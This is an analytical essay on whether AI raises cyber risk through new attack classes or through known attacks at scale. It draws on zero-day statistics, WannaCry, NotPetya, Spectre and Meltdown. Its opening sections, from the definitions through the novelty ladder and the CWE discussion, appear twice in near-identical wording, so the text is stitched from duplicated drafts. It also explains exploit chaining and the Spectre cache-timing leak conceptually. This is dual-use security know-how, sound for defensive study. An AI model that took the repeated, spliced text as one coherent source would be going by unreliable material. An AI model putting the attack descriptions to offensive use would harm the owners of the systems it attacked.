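# New Kinds of Attack Versus Known Kinds at Scale in AI Cyber Risk

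## The two worries and the terms needed to separate them

AI cyber risk is the danger that people using artificial intelligence, or AI systems acting on their own, will break into computer systems and steal from them, disrupt them or destroy them. An attacker usually picks a target, looks for a weakness, builds a way to exploit it, gets in, and keeps that access long enough to do the damage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems can now help at several of these stages, and their progress at skills such as programming has led to concern about the frequency and severity of attacks.

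That concern combines two worries, which rest on different assumptions about AI.

Every defence assumes something about what an attacker can do. The novelty worry is that an AI reasoning far better than any human security researcher might find and break an assumption that nobody knew they were making. No patch would exist, monitoring tools would have no pattern to match, and experts might need weeks to work out what was happening. Past attacks would be a poor guide to how much damage such an attack could do.

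The scale worry can hold even if AI never invents a new kind of attack. Software is full of ordinary mistakes, and much of it has stayed safe only because finding and using each mistake takes scarce, skilled labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) may not routinely discover unknown flaws, but can run whole attacks faster and more effectively than human attackers. It adds that agents make it easy to tailor an attack to each victim, which used to be worthwhile only for valuable targets. If agents also find flaws faster than defenders can repair them, the number of usable flaws grows, even though all of them are of familiar kinds.

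### Flaws, exploits and repair

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a particular piece of software, hardware or mathematics that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw to produce an effect the attacker wants. Developing an exploit can take more work than finding the flaw, because many flaws do no more than crash a program until somebody finds a way to control the crash.

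A recent case has both parts. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World*, describes how the security firm Calif used a new OpenAI model to find a flaw in the programming language Java. It was a memory-safety flaw, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Programmers have known about this class of flaw for decades. On its own, the flaw would normally crash the program. The researcher found it in an hour, built an exploit in two more hours, and spent less than $200 on the model. The exploit allowed remote code execution, the running of an attacker's own instructions on someone else's machine over a network.

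Attackers most often want remote code execution. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review from Google's threat intelligence group, found that it was the main use of unpatched flaws in 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reported Google's claim that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to allow it. Part of that difference could come from what people ask the models to look for.

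A hardened system is one built and configured to resist attack, with known flaws patched and several layers of defence. Modern browsers, for example, run a web page's code inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few permissions. A single flaw rarely gets an attacker all the way into such a system, so the attacker needs an exploit chain, a sequence of flaws in which each gives the access needed to exploit the next. Charrier and colleagues describe a chain on Android phones that combined flaws in the Chrome browser, the graphics chip's software library and the chip's driver. Browser flaws made up less than 10% of the unpatched flaws that attackers used in 2025. The Google analysts read this as a sign that hardening works, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

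Repair time runs from the moment attackers can use a flaw to the moment most affected systems have the fix. It continues after a patch is released, because machines that have not installed the patch are still vulnerable and anyone who studies it can learn what the flaw was. In November 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had uncovered an AI framework for studying patches this way. Charrier and colleagues had already seen the gap shrink between the public disclosure of a flaw and its widespread use by several groups.

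The scale worry depends heavily on repair time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to a strong flaw-finding model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) used the project to test whether a flood of AI discoveries would overwhelm the people who check and fix them. Access led to more disclosures, with no detectable slowdown in repair. This is encouraging, but it concerns firms with privileged access, and public records of fixes don't show how many machines have installed them.

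### Zero-days are mostly old kinds of flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet been able to fix. Google's analysts use a narrower definition, counting only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Under either definition, the flaw is new to the maker but may or may not belong to a new class.

An attack class is a family of attacks that break the same kind of security assumption, and the great majority of recorded zero-days belong to familiar classes. Of the 90 that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025, roughly 35% were memory-safety flaws, and many of the rest came from equally well-known problems, such as software that accepts commands hidden in ordinary input. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* counted 41 zero-days for 2022, of which 17 were variants of previously reported flaws. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild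 in 2021*, Stone (2022) reviewed 58 cases for Project Zero, Google's team for hunting such flaws. She classed 39 of them as memory corruption, and only two of the 58 stood out as novel.

Finding a zero-day no longer takes much skill, either. In November 2026, a journalist with no coding experience found a critical one in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) says it took him six hours and two free AI models. Finding this vulnerability did not amount to inventing a new form of attack.

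There are two reasons not to read too much into these counts. First, they include only the zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, and a truly new kind of attack is the most likely to escape detection. Second, Stone expects attackers to look for new classes once the old ones become hard to use, and in 2021 the old ones still worked well. The counts therefore reflect what attackers have needed more than what is possible. If AI helped defenders remove the familiar flaws, attackers would have more reason to look for new kinds of attack.

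In the testing of AI models, "novel" can also mean that the model could not have memorized the flaw. Anthropic tests its models on zero-days partly because a model that reproduces a published flaw may be remembering it. Finding a zero-day is good evidence that a model can discover flaws for itself, but the flaw may still be of a known kind.

### Five rungs of novelty

Since "new" covers so much, it helps to arrange the possibilities as a ladder, from least to most novel.

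1. A new flaw of a known class. Calif's Java flaw was memory corruption in a component where nobody had reported it.
2. A new variant, in which a known flaw comes back in a form that the existing fix misses. The first zero-day on Project Zero's list for 2022 got around Microsoft's patch for a Windows flaw from the year before.
3. A new way of chaining known steps. FORCEDENTRY, a 2021 attack on iPhones, escaped the phone's sandbox using only errors of program logic, where attackers nearly always rely on memory corruption.
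4. A new attack class. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, leaks secrets through the guesses that a processor makes to save time.
5. A broken cryptographic assumption, meaning that somebody solves a mathematical problem whose difficulty protects a form of encryption or digital signature. A fast way to factor large numbers would do this to the widely used RSA system.

A novel attack class, in the strict sense, breaks an assumption that defenders did not know they were relying on, so no existing defence was designed for it. Spectre fits this definition. Cryptography is a little different, because cryptographers write their assumptions down and spend decades attacking them. It still belongs on the top rung, because encryption often has no second layer behind it and because all systems that share a broken assumption fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Until recently,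 this rung also looked the furthest from AI's reach. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) left cryptography out of its analysis as beyond the AI of the time. By December 2026, Zorz had reported in *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (2026) that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had found flaws in widely used cryptography.

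### Sorting finely or coarsely

The number of new classes that appear in a year depends on how finely one sorts them. MITRE maintains a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, and its *CWE Glossary* defines four levels of detail: pillar, class, base and variant. A pillar, such as "incorrect calculation", is as abstract as possible, while a base entry is specific enough to suggest methods of detection and prevention. Debricked's *What is a security weakness?* follows one familiar mistake down the lower three levels. The class is failing to keep operations inside a memory buffer, the base is copying data without checking its size, and the variant is an overflow in the region of memory called the stack. Working correctly from the same data, someone who counts variants will find new kinds of flaw fairly often, while someone who counts pillars will almost never find one.

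FORCEDENTRY is the best example I know of a single attack that fits both descriptions.

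## The two worries and the terms needed to separate them

AI cyber risk is the danger that people using artificial intelligence, or AI systems acting on their own, will break into computer systems and steal from them, disrupt them or destroy them. An attacker usually picks a target, looks for a weakness, builds a way to use it, gets in, and keeps that access long enough to do the damage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems can now help at several of these stages, and their progress at skills such as programming has raised concern about both the frequency and the severity of attacks.

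That concern combines two worries, which rest on different assumptions about AI.

Every defence assumes something about what an attacker can do. The novelty worry is that an AI that reasons far better than any human security researcher might find and break an assumption nobody knew they were making. No patch would exist, monitoring tools would have no pattern to match, and experts might need weeks just to work out what was happening. Past attacks would be a poor guide to how bad this could get.

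The scale worry requires only known kinds of attack. Software is full of ordinary mistakes, and much of it has stayed safe only because finding and using each mistake takes scarce, skilled labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives a strong version of this worry, arguing that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can run whole attacks faster and more effectively than human attackers, even if they do not routinely discover unknown flaws. They also make it cheap to tailor an attack to each victim. If agents also find flaws faster than defenders can repair them, the number of usable flaws grows, even though every one is of a familiar kind.

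### Flaws, exploits and repair

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a single mistake in a particular piece of software, hardware or mathematics that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method that uses the flaw to achieve what the attacker wants. Developing the exploit can take more work than finding the flaw, since many flaws only crash a program until somebody finds a way to control the crash.

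*AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Calif recently found in the programming language Java with a new OpenAI model. It was a memory-safety flaw, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Programmers have known about this class of flaw for decades. The flaw would normally crash the program, but the researcher built an exploit that lets an attacker run their own instructions on someone else's machine over a network (remote code execution). Finding the flaw took an hour, building the exploit took two more, and using the model cost less than $200.

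Attackers most often want remote code execution. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review from Google's threat intelligence group, found that it was the main use of unpatched flaws in 2025. Google also says that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to allow it (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Part of that difference could come from what people ask the models to look for.

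A hardened system is one built and configured to resist attack, with known flaws patched and several layers of defence. Modern browsers, for example, run a web page's code inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few permissions. A single flaw rarely gets an attacker into such a system, so attackers usually need an exploit chain, which uses several flaws in sequence, each giving the access needed to exploit the next. Charrier and colleagues describe a chain on Android phones that combined a flaw in the Chrome browser, another in the software library for the graphics chip, and a third in the chip's driver. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the unpatched flaws that attackers used in 2025. The Google analysts read this as a sign that hardening works, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

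Repair time runs from the moment attackers can use a flaw to the moment most affected systems have the fix. It continues after a patch is released because machines without the patch are still vulnerable, and anyone can study the patch to learn what the flaw was. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google has uncovered an AI framework for doing this. Charrier and colleagues had already seen a shrinking gap between a flaw's public disclosure and its widespread use by several groups.

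The scale worry depends heavily on repair time, and some of the evidence is encouraging. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to a model that is good at finding flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) used the project to test whether a flood of AI discoveries would overwhelm the people who check and fix them. Access led to more disclosures, with no detectable slowdown in repair. However, this result concerns firms with privileged access, and public records of fixes don't show how many machines have installed them.

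### Zero-days are mostly old kinds of flaw

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet been able to fix. Google's analysts define it more narrowly, as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Under either definition, a zero-day may belong to a known class of flaws or a new one.

An attack class is a family of attacks that break the same kind of security assumption, and the great majority of recorded zero-days belong to familiar classes. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025. Roughly 35% were memory-safety flaws, and many of the rest came from other well-known problems, such as software that accepts commands hidden in ordinary input. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* counted 41 for 2022, of which 17 were variants of previously reported flaws. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*,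 reviewed 58 cases for Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws. She classed 39 as memory corruption, and only two of the 58 stood out as novel.

Finding a zero-day no longer takes much skill. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (November 2026), Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, describes finding a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. It took six hours and two free AI models. Finding a flaw this way does not amount to inventing a new form of attack.

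The counts are limited evidence for two reasons. First, they include only the zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, and truly new kinds of attack are the most likely to escape detection. Second, Stone expects attackers to look for new classes once the old ones become hard to use, and in 2021 the old ones still worked well. So the counts are better evidence of what attackers have needed than of what is possible. If AI helped defenders fix the familiar flaws, attackers would have more reason to look for new classes.

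In tests of AI models, "novel" can also mean that a flaw has not been published. Anthropic tests its models on zero-days partly because a model that reproduces a published flaw may be remembering the answer. Finding a zero-day is good evidence that a model can discover flaws for itself, but the flaw may still be of a known kind.

### Five rungs of novelty

Since "new" covers so much, it helps to arrange the possibilities as a ladder, from least to most novel.

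1. A new flaw of a known class. Calif's Java flaw was memory corruption that earlier researchers had missed.
2. A new variant, in which a known flaw comes back in a form that the existing fix misses. The first zero-day on Project Zero's list for 2022 got around Microsoft's patch for a Windows flaw from the year before.
3. A new way of chaining known steps. FORCEDENTRY, a 2021 attack on iPhones, escaped the phone's sandbox using only errors of program logic, where attackers usually rely on memory corruption.
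4. A new attack class. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, leaks secrets through the guesses that a processor makes to save time.
5. A broken cryptographic assumption, meaning that somebody solves a mathematical problem whose difficulty protects a form of encryption or digital signature. A fast way to factor large numbers would do this to the widely used RSA system.

A novel attack class, in the strict sense, breaks an assumption that defenders did not know they were relying on, so no existing defence addresses it. Spectre fits this definition exactly. Cryptography is a little different, because cryptographers write their assumptions down and spend decades attacking them. It belongs at the top because encryption often has no second layer behind it, and because every system that shares the broken assumption fails together (a common-mode failure). Until recently, it also looked furthest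 from AI's reach. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) left cryptography out of its analysis as beyond the AI of the time, but *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AI has since made discoveries in this area.

### Sorting finely or coarsely

The number of new kinds of flaw that appear in a year depends on how finely they are sorted. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines four levels of detail in its *CWE Glossary*: pillar, class, base and variant. A pillar is the most abstract, such as "incorrect calculation", while a base entry is specific enough to suggest methods of detection and prevention. Debricked's *What is a security weakness?* describes one mistake at the lower three levels. The class is a failure to keep operations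 inside a memory buffer, the base is copying data without checking its size, and the variant is an overflow in the region of memory called the stack. Counting variants will therefore turn up new kinds of flaw fairly often, while counting pillars will almost never do so, and both counts can be correct for the same data.

FORCEDENTRY is a known kind of attack, memory corruption, if classified by its flaw, but a new kind if classified by its technique. The flaw was an integer overflow, a number too large for the space the program had set aside for it, in code that decodes images inside PDF files. Stone calls the flaw a classic, and MITRE has a standing entry for integer overflows that lead to buffer overflows because the pair is so common. The exploit used the decoder's own operations to build a small virtual computer. Samuel Groß and Ian Beer, who analyzed it, ranked it among the most technically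 sophisticated exploits they had ever seen.

A working test avoids most of this. An attack is not novel in the sense relevant to the novelty worry, however ingenious it is, if defenders would have stopped it by applying their existing defences against known classes everywhere and without error. By this test FORCEDENTRY is old, because the exploit could not have started if the decoder had checked its arithmetic. Chains of known steps are generally old too, since breaking one link stops the chain. Spectre is new because it could leak data from programs that contained no mistake in the ordinary sense. An attack that breaks a cryptographic assumption is also new, because even flawless software would still rely on the broken mathematics.

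Design errors are harder to classify as new or known. Charrier and colleagues point out that software with such an error behaves as its designers intended, which makes the error hard for them to detect. This class of error is old, but no general-purpose defence against it exists. It seems right to count design errors as known, because defenders know that their security depends on getting the design right, though a reasonable person could disagree.

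### Novelty and scale together

The test measures only novelty. Nobody applies every known defence everywhere, so an attack that the test classes as old may still succeed against many systems. Novelty and scale are separate questions, so there are four combinations of new or old attacks at small or large scale.

| | Few targets | Very many targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | Spyware on the phones of chosen people, as with FORCEDENTRY | Scaled exploitation: attackers find and use many ordinary flaws faster and more cheaply than defenders can repair them |
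| **Novel class** | A state discovers a new class, keeps it secret and uses it against a few rivals | Attackers turn a new class on every system that shares the broken assumption |

Attackers don't need many flaws to reach many victims if the product they exploit has many customers. According to Charrier and colleagues, extortionists in 2025 exploited one such product, Oracle's business software, weeks before a patch existed and then wrote to executives at numerous organisations. The scale worry about AI is that attacks could also involve many flaws in many products at the same time.

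A new class of flaw can also lead to attacks at scale. Once somebody understands the class, they can use it to find individual flaws, and AI agents could search for those flaws just as they search for memory corruption. But mass use exposes a secret technique and lets defenders start work on a response. That should restrain a spy who wants lasting access much more than someone who wants to cause as much damage as possible in a single day.

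### Where two reviews draw the line

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a survey of 226 sources on advanced AI and critical infrastructure, comes close to separating the two worries. One of its research questions is about "novel attack vectors", meaning offensive capabilities that were previously infeasible or impractical. Another is about how AI amplifies existing techniques in scale, speed, sophistication or precision. The survey calls amplification "mechanistically distinct" from the creation of novel capabilities. But it groups its findings on novel attack vectors under "skill democratization", together with the question of who now has the skill to attack. Its examples are AI-written malware and automated phishing, which are new to the people who can now carry them out but which security teams have dealt with for years.

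The word "impractical" is part of the problem, because an attack that was previously just too expensive counts as novel once AI makes it cheap. Thapa and colleagues also excluded from their survey speculative discussions of AI risk that lacked a concrete mechanism. This is a sensible rule for a review of evidence, but an unforeseen class of attack has no concrete mechanism to describe, so its absence from their findings is weak evidence that no such class exists.

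Guo and colleagues combine the two worries by defining the marginal risk of advanced AI as novel threats that it has "either introduced or amplified" through deliberate misuse, beyond traditional attack methods. Their procedure focuses more on amplification, because they divide existing attacks into seven steps and assess how far AI has affected each one, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use in the real world. They conclude that AI will probably favour attackers in the short term. It would be a mistake to cite this as a forecast of new classes of attack, because it is mainly about known attacks getting easier.

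Another common division is based on who does the work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates "uplift", where AI helps a human attacker, from "autonomy", where AI carries out the attack from start to finish. Both worries apply to each, because a human with AI help or an autonomous agent may use old techniques or discover a new class of attack.

### What counts as catastrophic

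An attack is catastrophic if it kills many people, cuts off an essential service such as power, water, hospital care or payments across much of a country for weeks, or does enough economic damage to set back a national economy. These boundaries are rough, but all concern consequences for people. Most harm from AI-enabled attacks falls well short of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats economic loss as the main type of harm, alongside psychological, reputational and physical harm, and associates the risk to life mainly with attacks on critical infrastructure.

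Technical severity describes what an attacker could do to a machine, while the consequences depend on what the machine is for, how many others fail with it, and how quickly people can restore service or manage without it. Calif's Java flaw was severe, and about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java, but a flaw does no harm if everyone patches it before anyone exploits it. FORCEDENTRY was highly sophisticated, but it was aimed at individual phones. An ordinary, decades-old mistake in the software that runs a power grid could do far more harm than either.

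## WannaCry, NotPetya and Spectre: damage and novelty before AI

In 2017 two computer worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did billions of dollars of damage by exploiting a kind of flaw that programmers had understood for decades. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening it. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks of a new class that affected processors in billions of devices. Nobody has publicly documented comparable damage from them.

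### EternalBlue and WannaCry

Both worms relied on EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for Windows. According to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018), it exploits three bugs in SMB, the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and bypasses the random placement of data in memory. The central step is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Buffer overflows are a well-known type of memory-safety flaw, on the lowest rung of the novelty ladder.

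The flaw was dangerous because it was in SMB, which ran on Windows machines throughout a typical office and accepted messages from other machines on the network. The exploit allowed remote code execution without any action by the user, so a program carrying it could spread on its own.

The NSA knew about the flaw for several years without telling Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, according to Microsoft's *Analysis of the Shadow Brokers release and mitigation with Windows 10* (2017), a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of NSA tools that included EternalBlue, which anyone could then use.

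WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. It was ransomware, which locks people's files and demands payment. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It might have spread much further, but on the evening of 12 May a security researcher activated a kill switch by registering a web address that the worm checked before locking a machine.

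WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not a specific target. It locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost.

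Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but they didn't have the patch. People often blame old software instead. The service's digital agency had sent out critical alerts in March and April, but it could not force hospitals to act, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, the agency had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. The National Audit Office adds that properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines.

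### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. It first entered networks through a malicious update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program. Microsoft (2017) traced some of the first infections to the program's legitimate updater, which launched the worm at around 10:30 GMT that day. Customers who followed security experts' advice to keep software up to date were therefore the first exposed.

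Once inside a network, NotPetya collected passwords and open login sessions from each machine and used them with Windows' own administration tools to reach others, including those that had the March patch. On machines without the patch, it could also use EternalBlue or a second leaked exploit, EternalRomance. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and saw infections in another 64 countries.

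Gofman (2017), a security researcher at Microsoft, judged the steps NotPetya used to spread "sophisticated and well tested". But poisoned updates, stolen passwords and memory corruption were all known techniques, so NotPetya was at most a new way of chaining them. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the UK and US governments both blamed the Russian military, and cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

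### What the worms cost

The loss estimates depend heavily on what they include. *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* (Alford) describes research at Imperial College London that put the cost of hospital activity lost to WannaCry at almost £6 million. The health department estimated the attack's cost to the NHS at £92 million (Digital Health, 2018). Most of the gap comes from £73 million of IT costs, which the Imperial figure leaves out.

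The usual estimate of WannaCry's worldwide losses is $4 billion. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a study of loss estimates for 24 costly cyber events since 1998, traces this figure to the analytics firm Cyence. Johansmeyer found three sources for it, but they are probably repeating one estimate.

The firmest figures for NotPetya's damage come from the companies it hit. The Council on Foreign Relations lists losses of $200 million to $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, $300 million at FedEx and about $150 million at the food company Mondelez. The drug maker Merck reported a loss of $300 million for one quarter and expected a similar loss in the next. It also had to borrow HPV vaccine from a US emergency stockpile. The security firm Cybereason put total reported losses at $1.2 billion, which excluded companies that had published no figure.

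The standard estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion, which Johansmeyer attributes to the White House. The official statement, as quoted in ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware* (2018), was only that the attack caused "billions of dollars in damage". Johansmeyer regards $8 billion to $10 billion as a tight range of estimates, but the lower figure matches an off-the-cuff remark he made at an insurance workshop. He rejects as outliers the $3 billion and $57 billion at the ends of a range from the research organisation RAND, though that range may better reflect how uncertain the damage is.

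Still, even the lowest of these worldwide figures is large for attacks that depended so much on one leaked exploit. The attacks were not the costliest on record, however. Johansmeyer ranks NotPetya tenth after adjusting for inflation, behind mostly email worms from the early 2000s, such as MyDoom and ILOVEYOU. The estimates for those worms are even less reliable, but the worms did not need a new class of attack either.

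The 2017 worms are good evidence that a known kind of flaw can do great damage. They are weaker evidence about what happens when attackers have thousands of such flaws, because EternalBlue was a rare tool from one of the world's best-funded agencies. Part of the concern about AI and scale is that tools like EternalBlue will no longer be rare.

### How Spectre and Meltdown leak data

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value to arrive from main memory. In speculative execution, it guesses which path the program will take and continues along it instead of waiting. If the guess is right, the work is already done; otherwise, the processor discards the results and returns to a saved checkpoint.

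However, after the processor throws away the results, the data it fetched while guessing stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory. Data in the cache takes measurably less time to read, and *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to use this timing difference to leak data.

Suppose a program checks that each request falls within a permitted range before it looks anything up. An attacker sends valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will pass, and then sends an invalid one. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret outside the range and fetches data from a memory location that depends on the secret's value. Then the check fails and the processor discards the work, but the fetched data is still in the cache. The attacker can then time reads of all the candidate locations and work out the secret from which one is fast.

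*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the timing step with 256 pages of memory, one for each value a byte can take. After the processor had briefly worked with the number 84 and discarded the result, only page 84 was quick to read.

Meltdown exploits out-of-order execution, in which a processor starts on later instructions before it has finished earlier ones. Operating systems rely on the processor to stop ordinary programs from reading the memory of the kernel, the core of the system. The affected Intel chips blocked these reads only after they had fetched the data and begun to work with it, which left a trace in the cache. An ordinary program could use that trace to read the kernel's memory, and through it data belonging to other programs.

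Chip designers had wrongly assumed that discarded work could not affect security, because the processor undid its official results. Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on processors from Intel and AMD and on ARM-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. Lipp and colleagues found that Meltdown worked on Intel designs going back to at least 2010.

### Was it really a new class?

Spectre was arguably only a new combination of known steps. Researchers had been extracting secrets from timing and power use since the late 1990s, and some had already attacked caches and the parts of a processor that make predictions. Kocher and colleagues describe their method as combining techniques from three existing kinds of attack.

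I think Spectre still counts as a new class of attack, because the existing defences failed against it. Even programs with countermeasures against earlier cache-timing attacks could leak data. The isolation between programs, and between the containers in which much cloud software runs, also depended on the assumption that Spectre broke.

Meltdown is a harder case because a defence called KAISER already existed and happened to block most of the attack. Its designers had built it to stop a different leak, one that reveals where the kernel keeps its data. If every operating system had already adopted KAISER, Meltdown would mostly have failed, so it was not novel under a literal reading of the test in the previous section. That seems wrong to me, since nobody knew that KAISER would help against Meltdown. Spectre is a clearer example of a novel attack because KAISER does nothing against it.

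### What repair cost

Meltdown was relatively easy to fix. The researchers told the companies before publishing, and by the time the work came out, Windows, Linux and Apple's desktop system all had versions of a fix called KAISER ready to release. But KAISER slows programs down. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains, operating systems had kept the kernel's memory mapped into every program because this made switching between the two faster. KAISER removes most of that mapping, so the slowdown is small for a program that rarely calls on the kernel but can be much larger for a busy server that calls on it constantly.

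Spectre had no complete fix. Kocher and colleagues could offer only makeshift countermeasures for particular processors. They expected a sound solution to require new chip designs, so a full repair had to wait until people replaced their hardware.

Researchers kept finding related attacks. In *Fallout*, Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) leaked data from a part of the processor that nobody had explored in this way before. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) cites many variants of both Spectre and Meltdown.

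EternalBlue had a patch before the public knew about the exploit, while new attacks in the Spectre family were still appearing years later. If harm depended mainly on repair time, Spectre should have done much more harm than EternalBlue.

### Why the new class did less harm

Very little harm from processor flaws has been recorded. Stone wrote in April 2022 that a dataset going back to mid-2014 contained no known real-world use of zero-days against processor flaws. Johansmeyer's list of costly events also does not include Spectre or Meltdown.

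Neither absence is conclusive. Spectre stopped being a zero-day once it was public, so Stone's data would not include later attacks that used it. Reading memory through timing doesn't crash programs or lock files, so victims might never notice. Johansmeyer looked for attacks with many victims, so he would not have counted the cost of slower servers and extra engineering. Spies could have used Spectre undetected, but destruction on the scale of NotPetya would have been hard to miss.

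One reason for the difference is that EternalBlue worked across a network, whereas a Meltdown attacker already had to be running code on the victim's machine. That requirement was less of a barrier than it sounds. Kocher and colleagues read a browser's memory using JavaScript, which web pages run, and some cloud customers share a physical machine with strangers. But neither route let an attacker move from one office computer to the next.

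Spectre and Meltdown also yielded less, because they let an attacker read data but not change it or take control. Lipp and colleagues read memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, at which copying 16 gigabytes would take about nine hours. Spectre also had to be tailored to the victim's software. Stolen passwords and keys can still lead to control, and Minkin and colleagues showed that Fallout could reveal where the kernel keeps its data, which helps with memory-corruption attacks. A leak of this kind would therefore be one of several steps in an exploit chain.

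The difference in damage seems to depend more on what an attacker could do with each flaw than on coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the makers before the public. Coordinated disclosure is the most common explanation, and it clearly helped with Meltdown, but I doubt that it explains most of the difference. Microsoft had patched EternalBlue a month before the leak, and the worms still spread to many unpatched machines. Spectre became public without a full fix, and no disaster followed.

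Finally, attackers had easier options than Spectre. NotPetya stole passwords with a tool that resembled Mimikatz, a well-known program for extracting them from Windows, so it didn't need a delicate attack on the processor. As long as ordinary methods work this well, attackers have little reason to use a new class of attack unless it does something those methods can't.

### Were the defenders just lucky?

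Two cases are not much to generalise from, and a third shows that known kinds of flaw don't reliably lead to disaster. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote desktop service that allowed remote code execution and that a worm could have used to spread. Microsoft even issued fixes for versions of Windows it no longer supported. No outbreak like WannaCry followed. Whether a flaw is of a known kind is a poor predictor of damage by itself.

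The more serious objection is that Spectre and Meltdown did little harm because friendly researchers found them first. Some evidence supports this. Vulnerable Intel chips had been on sale for years, and any intelligence agency could have found the flaws in that time. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero found Meltdown independently of Lipp and colleagues, and Project Zero's work partly overlapped with the Spectre research. If several friendly teams could find these attacks around the same time, a hostile team probably could have too. It was also lucky that somebody had already built KAISER for another reason.

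An intelligence agency found the flaw behind EternalBlue, kept it secret for years and then lost control of the exploit. If the same had happened with Meltdown, it could have been a very serious espionage problem. An attacker could have rented space in a vulnerable cloud service and read the secrets of other customers on the same machine, with no patch available and nobody looking for the attack.

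If attackers had found Meltdown first, it would probably not have been another NotPetya. The attack itself would still have required code running on each machine and could still only have read data. So luck probably explains much of why the secrets stayed safe, but less of why there was no mass destruction.

This reply only covers Spectre and Meltdown. Another new class might work remotely and give full control, and nothing about novelty rules that out.

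The defenders had some luck with the worms as well. WannaCry had a kill switch, and someone found it within hours. It also struck on a Friday, so most GP surgeries were about to close for the weekend.

### How often real attackers use something new

Two episodes are too few to show how common new attacks are, but the yearly reviews of zero-days provide a useful check. Project Zero began tracking zero-days used in real attacks in 2014, and its review of 2021 addresses novelty most directly. Stone examined 58 zero-days for that review and found that two stood out as novel.

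Both were part of FORCEDENTRY, the iPhone attack described in the previous section, and neither opened a new attack class in the strict sense. The year's 58 cases therefore included no new classes and arguably one strikingly original attack.

Software maintainers already knew about some of the other vulnerabilities. Two of the seven Android zero-days were in Linux, on which Android is built. Linux developers had discussed one of them in 2016 and written a patch, but never submitted it. They did not fix the flaw until July 2021, after someone caught attackers using it. They fixed the other promptly, but the fix took 14 months to reach Android.

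Stone acknowledges serious gaps in the count. The total rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021 mainly because detection and disclosure improved. At least 12 of the 58 would probably have stayed unknown if Apple and Google had not started saying in their security notices which flaws attackers were using. Almost no zero-days were on record for messaging apps, and none for cloud services, although attackers surely want both. Stone asks whether researchers keep seeing the same patterns because those are the ones they know how to detect.

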